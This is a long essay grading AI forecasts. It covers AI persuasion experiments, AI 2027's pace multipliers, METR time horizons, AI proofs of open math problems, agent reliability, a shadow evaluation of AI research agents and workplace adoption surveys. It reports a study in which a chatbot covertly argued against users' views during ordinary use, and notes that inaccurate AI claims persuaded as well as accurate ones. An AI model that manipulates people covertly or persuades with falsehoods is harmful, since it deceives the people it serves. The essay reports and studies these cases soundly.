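AI has beaten skilled people at persuasion by a wide margin, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

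The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI also beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Forty-three of the debaters then trained for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been chance.

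Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's advantage to volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When they limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

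A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

A second study found that chatbots were much less persuasive when they argued covertly during ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved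 attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Neither study tests what the essay predicted. Velez and colleagues measured opinions rather than acts, and had no human persuaders for comparison. A voter who changes their mind about an economic policy may also end up closer to their own interests. The donation experiment does include human persuaders, and it measures an act that costs people money. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of evidence, though someone could argue that giving away money is against a person's self-interest by definition. Their essay discusses an earlier study in which people could forfeit a £20 bonus to charity, and objects that people often give to charity voluntarily. That objection is stronger for the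 donation experiment's £1. They made it more than a year before Hackenburg's results, so they didn't invent it to explain those results away.

A real test might have both paid salespeople and AIs try to talk participants into a clearly worse financial deal, with enough money at stake for the loss to hurt. The persuasion prediction remains ungraded until someone runs such a test.

The reasoning behind the forecast has fared worse. Narayanan and Kapoor gave persuasion as an example of an area where people already perform close to the limit, and they wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most real tasks. In Hackenburg's experiments, speed accounted for nearly all of the AI's advantage. None of the 275 people whose persuasiveness the researchers estimated individually outperformed the AI in their main analysis, so people were evidently not near the limit at changing opinions in a text chat.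 The essay allows for minor human weaknesses, and a defender could count slow typing as one, but that would stretch the allowance a long way, because campaigns now use text messages to reach voters.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies but finds no evidence of such persuasion outside them, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use AI. Even the most persuasive AI can have little effect, because people have to be willing to sit through its argument.

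### The scorecard for *AI 2027*

The fast camp is easier to grade because *AI 2027* contains dozens of dated numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the results as pace multipliers, where 1 means on schedule.

OpenAI's market value makes a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a rough multiplier:

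Pace multiplier = 2 months ÷ 6 months ≈ 0.33

If a predicted level has not been reached yet, a scorer can compare actual and predicted progress by a given date. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. In raw points, progress was about 0.19 times the predicted gain.

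Other forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The time horizon for coding tasks at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace in a central version of the scenario's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The estimated speed-up that AI gives to research inside the labs was behind schedule, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

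Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but the figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. Grouping related predictions into categories first gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results can differ because a category with many predictions counts for more when each prediction has equal weight. Suppose one category has four predictions at 90% of the predicted pace and another has a single prediction at 30%. The average over the five predictions is 78%, but the average over the two categories is 60%. They considered the category figure the better guide, although it made their forecast look less accurate.

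They judged that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on pace. The scenario predicted that in 2025 AI assistants would be able to order a meal but would struggle to find regular users, while coding agents would quietly begin to change how programmers worked. Both descriptions fit the year reasonably well, but they are less precise than the scenario's numerical predictions, so a sympathetic grader can more easily count them as correct.

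In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by the multiplier of 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and after allowing for this they arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

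In July 2026 they added a note that, based on newer data, the pace was about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. It also updated the forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

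| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

In February Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s, so both have moved closer to the original scenario. One of their methods extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to making them 20 times as fast. He assumes that the gain over working without AI (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The weak point is the starting value, since his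 own lower bound for the present speed-up is 1.04.

These authors graded their own predictions. They chose how to group them and had to estimate some outcomes, such as the size of the largest training run, because companies keep them secret. They did disclose the error in their graph and use the lower average as their headline figure. Outsiders can also easily check some of the predictions. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the scenario predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

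A multiplier somewhat below 1 is also roughly what *AI 2027*'s authors expected, since their median dates were later than the scenario's. The main limitation is that nearly everything graded so far continues trends that were visible in early 2025. The scenario's distinctive claim was that progress would accelerate sharply once AI took over AI research, and a pace multiplier for 2025 can't test that.

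### Who else was wrong, and in which direction

*AI 2027* was too fast on most of its numbers for 2025. Most other forecasters were too slow.

One of the clearest misses was the superforecasters' forecast for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that in the 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters also underestimated AI's result on MATH. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Scored as a yes-or-no question, this gives the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Over all 38 questions that had resolved by then, the two groups were equally accurate, so the superforecasters had not lost their general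 skill but had a blind spot about AI, which the experts mostly shared.

The pattern continued with forecasts made in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd found that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Some of his comparisons come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025.

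| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
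| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the first two rows show. Todd says his mistakes came partly from not knowing whether the 2024 speedup in AI progress would last. He often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the equivalent gain from 10% is to 20%, but he had been thinking of something closer to 12%.

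Like Lifland and Kokotajlo, Todd is grading his own forecasts. His 2025 article argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a reason to favor the finding that progress beat expectations. But the benchmark scores and revenues are public, so his conclusion doesn't depend on his judgment alone. He also lists one forecast that may turn out too high, his median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

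Even specialists in measuring AI progress underestimated its pace. Ajeya Cotra, who took the fast side in the dialogue with Narayanan, now works at METR, which measures time horizons. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the best AI at the end of the year would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks, compared with the little under 20 hours implied by the long-run trend. In February, METR measured a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months before. Seven weeks after making her forecast, Cotra abandoned it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December.

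She warned against taking the measurement literally. Its 95% interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Only 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time but only four reliably. Her new forecast might be impossible to grade, since she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure such an AI.

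### Mathematics

The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at the leading AI conferences. According to Todd, the respondents' median estimate was that AI would first solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered a $1 million prize for each.

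In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that the proof extends to a more general form of the hypothesis, and that a separate proof of the general form, made without AI, became public the same day.

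The surveyed researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. Todd had given the event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the event, and when he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

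In their joint essay, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Whether the proofs of 2026 contradict this depends on whether mathematics counts as science and on how much people guided the work. A mathematician took part in the Riemann proof, for example. But the proofs came more than two years before that date, and the expectation both camps shared now looks too cautious.

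Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can train on an enormous number of problems without waiting for real-world feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the easiest tasks to measure are the least likely to resemble professional work. Most of the tests on which forecasters underestimated the speed of progress use easily measured tasks.

### Capability forecasts and effect forecasts

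These underestimates count heavily against people who predicted slow capability growth. Among the slow forecasters, they weaken Erdil's case most, because he doesn't expect AI that can fully replace a remote worker until around 2045. They mostly don't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because the two accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely and wrote that their argument for slow effects holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Apart from their two exceptions, they made almost no capability forecasts that could turn out wrong.

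Forecasts of economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of capability. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large change in economic growth or employment by late 2026, and none had come, though the same people underestimated what AI would be able to do. If they had known in 2025 how capable AI would be a year later, many of them would surely have raised their economic forecasts, and so far the higher forecasts would have been wrong. This is some evidence that the link between capability and economic effect is as loose as Narayanan and Kapoor think.

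It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the surprises are recent. The Navier–Stokes solution was only three months old in December 2026, and no theory of diffusion, fast or slow, predicts that a new capability will show up in national statistics within a quarter. Revenue responds sooner, and it again exceeded the forecasts, growing faster than superforecasters or even *AI 2027* had expected. But revenue measures how much AI businesses and consumers buy, and is weak evidence of how much more they produce with it.

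## Whether agents are reliable enough for real work

An AI that proves a famous conjecture may still not be reliable enough for a job, because employers need routine work done correctly nearly every time. Kapoor and Narayanan cited this capability-reliability gap as one reason it might take a decade or more to build products that made full use of the models of late 2024.

These forecasts could turn out wrong in two ways. Agents' reliability could rise about as fast as their capability, so that the gap closes within a few years, or people could find valuable uses for agents that often fail, as long as the failures are easy to spot. Both have happened to some extent in programming, but neither has gone far in work whose quality only an expert can judge.

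### How small errors add up

Most useful jobs have many steps, and an agent can go wrong at any of them. In the simplest model, every step has the same chance of success, the steps don't affect each other, and one mistake ruins the job:

Chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
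| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right fails almost one 20-step job in five. To finish 99% of such jobs, it could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps.

The same formula that seems to argue for slow progress can also support the opposite conclusion. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a job of about 690 steps. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the manageable job about ten times longer, so an improvement too small to notice in a single step can make a useless agent useful.

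The model also leaves out repair. A typing mistake rarely ruins a program, because the program fails to run and the programmer fixes it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five of them. Only 1% of steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, and the agent's success rate on a 20-step job rises from 36% to 82%. Repair works best when a mistake leaves a visible sign, such as a crash. A bad assumption at the start of a project may leave none, and the steps are then no longer independent, because all the later work builds on that assumption.

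### The promise for 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* compares this and similar promises with what customers got. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, had said ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks for users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, had announced a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

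The agents of 2025 were useful mainly to programmers. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could already handle multi-step programming problems, and the companies expected this skill to carry over to other work, but it mostly didn't. Newport describes one attempt in which ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. This is a single anecdote, but it's telling because the agent couldn't fix an error that was visible on the screen the whole time.

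Altman hedged with "may", and a generous grader could say that coding agents did join the workforce, but his forecast was wrong about office work in general. Newport goes further and concludes that nobody knows how to build the digital employees the industry promised. One disappointing year can't establish that, and the people he cites disagree about how to interpret the year. Gary Marcus thinks that agents built on language models will never do what was promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry had predicted too much too soon and preferred the phrase "Decade of the Agent".

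Altman's missed prediction supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than it might seem to. *AI 2027* also described the agents of 2025 as clumsy and expensive, and both camps later agreed that it would be unsurprising if agents still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. The agents' performance in 2025 therefore counts more against the sales claims made for them than against the fast forecasts.

Programming was the exception partly because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Scoring is easy when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and hard when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. An agent trained this way should be most reliable on tasks with easy-to-check results, where users can also catch its mistakes most easily.

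### Reliability in METR's time horizons

METR publishes time horizons at two success rates, 50% and 80%, so readers can track dependability separately from peak ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method behind its older set of tasks, which covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to try most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

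METR (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

Horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when OpenAI released the model in August 2025. These figures imply a β of about 0.8.

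The two figures can also be used to test the compounding model. If GPT-5 had made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but the actual figure was 25. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, it would have succeeded about 6% of the time, whereas METR's fitted curve gives about 24%. So GPT-5 failed more of the short tasks than compounding predicts, and probably fewer of the long ones. Steadily accumulating errors therefore explain only part of the pattern, because some tasks suit the model better than others regardless of length.

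METR's raw results support this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with an average success rate of 50% is far more useful if it always completes the same half of its tasks, because users can learn which ones to give it. If it instead succeeds on a random half of its attempts at any given task, they have to check everything. GPT-5 was somewhere between these two cases.

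A success rate of 80% is still low for a product, and Kapoor and Narayanan's imaginary food-delivery app was unusable at that rate. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a horizon of about nine minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. These estimates are rough, but they explain how a model that often finished two-hour tasks could seem so unreliable to people who gave it small errands.

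The longest 80% horizon of any model then grew sevenfold in eight months, reaching three hours by April 2026. On tasks of this kind, dependability clearly improved as capability advanced.

### METR's November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's old tasks to measure well. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which focused on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended ones.

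According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that the length of the tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. According to Cotra, this length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, so it grew somewhat less than fourfold a year.

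The working week is about 40 hours. If it is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, it already exceeds Cotra's January forecast but falls well short of her revised guess of over 100 hours. The difference doesn't mean much, though, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates, since paying experts to spend a week or more on each task is slow and expensive.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either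 direction. With an error that large, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the proportional growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

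#### Reliability as a delay

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, and expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, the capability-reliability gap on these tasks amounts to a delay. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon takes about nine months to reach today's 50% horizon. The same calculation for the extrapolated 99% horizon gives a delay of nearly two and a half years.

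A delay of two or three years is a serious problem for the slow view. At least for work that resembles METR's tasks, it is closer to what *AI 2027* predicted than to the much longer wait that Kapoor and Narayanan expected.

It depends on the ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons staying constant, which isn't certain. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for a 50% success rate and 63 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about 14. In March, METR corrected an error in its modelling, which lowered the 50% estimate to about 12 hours. The wider ratio could mean that the length of tasks agents can sometimes complete was growing faster than the length they can complete reliably. But the 50% estimate was very uncertain, which made the ratio uncertain too.

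METR warns against drawing conclusions about jobs from its time horizons. Its human times come from people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, since they come with full instructions, rarely involve other people, and can be scored by a computer. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap at a factor of 33 for tasks with 80% success.

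### Work without a quick check

METR's new set includes some tasks that need judgment, and models do much worse on them. In one, a model designs an evaluation of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's researchers score the designs, and they considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models score philosophical arguments less well than people do.

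The scores for designing evaluations have still risen. METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Evidently, Opus 5.5 can produce a respectable design that METR's staff still don't want to use. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish. There are only a few, and METR can't simply run a thousand more because each needs an expert's opinion.

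*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) examines judgment in more depth. It is part of the CRUX project, which began by testing whether an agent could build and publish a mobile app. In a method the researchers call shadow evaluation, they choose a strong paper that is not yet public and give an agent its question, but not the paper. The agent does its own research and writes it up, and the paper's original authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

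The team ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far they can be controlled. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. For each paper's research question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credit for experiments on rented graphics processors, and full web access. It could hand work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for criticism.

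Both papers failed. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables scored 1, and both graders were confident of their scores. They found the experiments poorly motivated and the writing almost impossible to understand. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper's grader called this "a huge leap".

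The agents handled the practical side of the research well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The researchers had to fix one software bug themselves. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. A forecast based on the compounding model would have been the same. It was wrong because these errors were obvious when they occurred and the agents could fix them.

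Their research decisions were much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, usually after a weak test on a small, hand-made dataset. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could see the balance and the researchers had encouraged them to use it. Each paper exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which alone would have led the conference to reject it without review.

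The agents failed despite being warned. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. But it listed the fatal problems next to trivial ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have started again. Noticing a mistake is enough to repair a crashed program, but fixing a flawed research plan also requires someone to see how much the mistake matters and give up days of work because of it.

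#### How much weight the study can bear

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also chosen their own approach to the question, which might have made them grade a different one more harshly. Several of them co-wrote the study, as did Kapoor and Narayanan, whose forecast is supported by its result. The team tried to compensate by publishing the reviews and, where it could, the agents' work. It also repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own agent software, and that agent failed in nearly all the same ways.

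AI has fared better in anonymous peer review. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, with some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a company can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and that chance plays a large part in reviewing. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the results suggested that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. That is a fair objection to relying on a single acceptance, but it gives little reason to think better of the papers that scored 1 and 2.

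The rejections are only mild evidence in the dispute between the two camps. In *AI 2027*, agents don't become better researchers than any human until autumn 2027, more than a year after this test. The study's own collaborators had also given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. An acceptance would have been more informative, because the slow camp would have had trouble explaining it. It is also unclear how much AI research needs this kind of originality. If much of the progress comes from improving numbers that a computer can check, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they still write bad papers.

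### Agents as employees

Research papers are an extreme case, since most workers could not write one for NeurIPS either. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested models on something closer to what Altman promised. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the institute's work and compared the results with the standard it sets for employees. All six fell short, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

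Epoch is a single employer whose work is largely research and analysis, so the result may not carry over to a call centre or an accounts department. A model that falls short of an employee's standard can also be very useful to an employee who checks its output. Still, almost two years after Altman's prediction, the two models at the top of the index could not take over the work of a small research institute without supervision. That fits the slow forecast well but does not contradict the fast one, in which people still do most jobs in early 2029.

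### A gap that moves

People disagree about whether the gap is closing partly because they measure it differently. A fairer measure holds the success rate fixed and tracks the length of the tasks agents can complete at that rate. By that measure, agents became much more dependable between August 2025 and April 2026, at least at software tasks that a computer can score. This counts against the idea that reliability needs a decade of separate work for each application. The gap never seems to close for someone who always gives an agent the hardest task it has any hope of completing. People hand over longer tasks as agents improve, so that person will see the agent fail about half the time every year.

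The gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between agents' performance on checkable and open-ended tasks is well documented. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, as they believe, because CRUX has tested research agents only within a single summer, and the one comparison over time, METR's evaluation-design task, shows models improving. Agents could be improving at both kinds of task but faster at checkable ones, in which case the gap would widen even as their judgment became good enough for many ordinary jobs.

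Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the research test regularly with better models. If the new papers start being accepted in 2027, judgment will look like one more obstacle that causes a delay of a few years, much as *AI 2027* would predict. If METR's horizons keep doubling while the graders keep giving 1s and 2s, Narayanan and Kapoor will have good evidence of a bottleneck that more capable models do not remove by themselves.

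## How widely and how deeply people and firms use AI

Even a perfectly reliable agent has no effect on the economy until people use it. Surveys of workers and firms measure how much they use AI, but the headline figures seem to conflict. In the first half of 2026, researchers could accurately report that AI had reached half of American workers, a fifth of firms or 6% of working hours, depending on what they measured.

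### Access, use, hours and reorganisation

Those figures measure different things. Access is the ability to use AI, which almost anyone with an internet connection gained once companies offered free chatbots. Any use is the share of people or firms that have used it, perhaps only once. Hours of use is the share of working time in which AI helps. Reorganised work is how far firms have changed their processes to take advantage of AI, and it matters most to the slow forecast. The factory owners who bought electric motors but kept their shafts, for example, had adopted electricity without reorganising their work.

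Narayanan and Kapoor think AI enthusiasts often mistake access for use. "Deployment is not diffusion", they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples was ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Then, with GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The low figure supports the distinction between access and use, but the rise suggests that a new default setting can sometimes increase use without people changing their habits.

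The share of workers who use AI at all can differ just as much from the share of working hours that involve AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, the source of the adoption figures in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their results for the second quarter of 2026. In the previous week, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work, but it had assisted only 6.3% of working hours.

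In a group of 100 of these workers, each with a 40-hour week, about 39 would have used AI during the week, and it would have assisted 252 of the group's 4,000 hours. That is about six and a half hours per user, so the average user did five sixths of the week's work without AI. Workers also estimated that AI had saved them 2.2% of all hours, or a little over two hours per user.

Hours of use counts only the time that people spend working with AI. If a company's software sends customers' complaints to a model without involving an employee, nobody reports any hours of use. The figure can even fall when AI takes over a task completely. The measure works well if AI remains a tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it would miss much of the automation that *AI 2027* describes.

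### Individual use since the essay

The essay's figures for August 2024, 40% of adults and 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, now look too low. The working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gave a range of 1% to 5% of hours. In the current data, 44.6% of adults were using generative AI in the third quarter of 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). The FRED Blog's figure for hours starts at 4.1%, above the top of the essay's range. Comparing the essay's range with the 2026 figure of 6.3% therefore exaggerates the growth.

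The figures in the table are comparable. Those for use at work come from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a September column for Equitable Growth by the same three economists.

| Measure (United States, ages 18 to 64) | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
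| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28% | 39% |
| Working hours that it assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours that it saves, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The number of people using AI at work each week rose by about 39% and AI-assisted hours by about 54%, so hours per user rose by only about a tenth. Experienced users may have increased their use by more, with new users who start slowly lowering the average. Capability grew much faster than hours per user, with the longest 80% time horizon growing sevenfold in eight months over part of the same period. The small rise in hours per user is what we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow-changing habits.

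The share of working hours assisted by AI rose by 2.2 percentage points in about a year and a half. This trend can still support forecasts of either slow or fast diffusion, depending on how one extends it. The share would reach half in about 30 years if it rose by a steady 1.5 points a year, but in a little over seven if it grew by a third each year. The two paths would reach 8.5% and 9.7% by the end of 2027, a difference that could easily go undetected in a survey, and about 12% and 20% by the spring of 2030.

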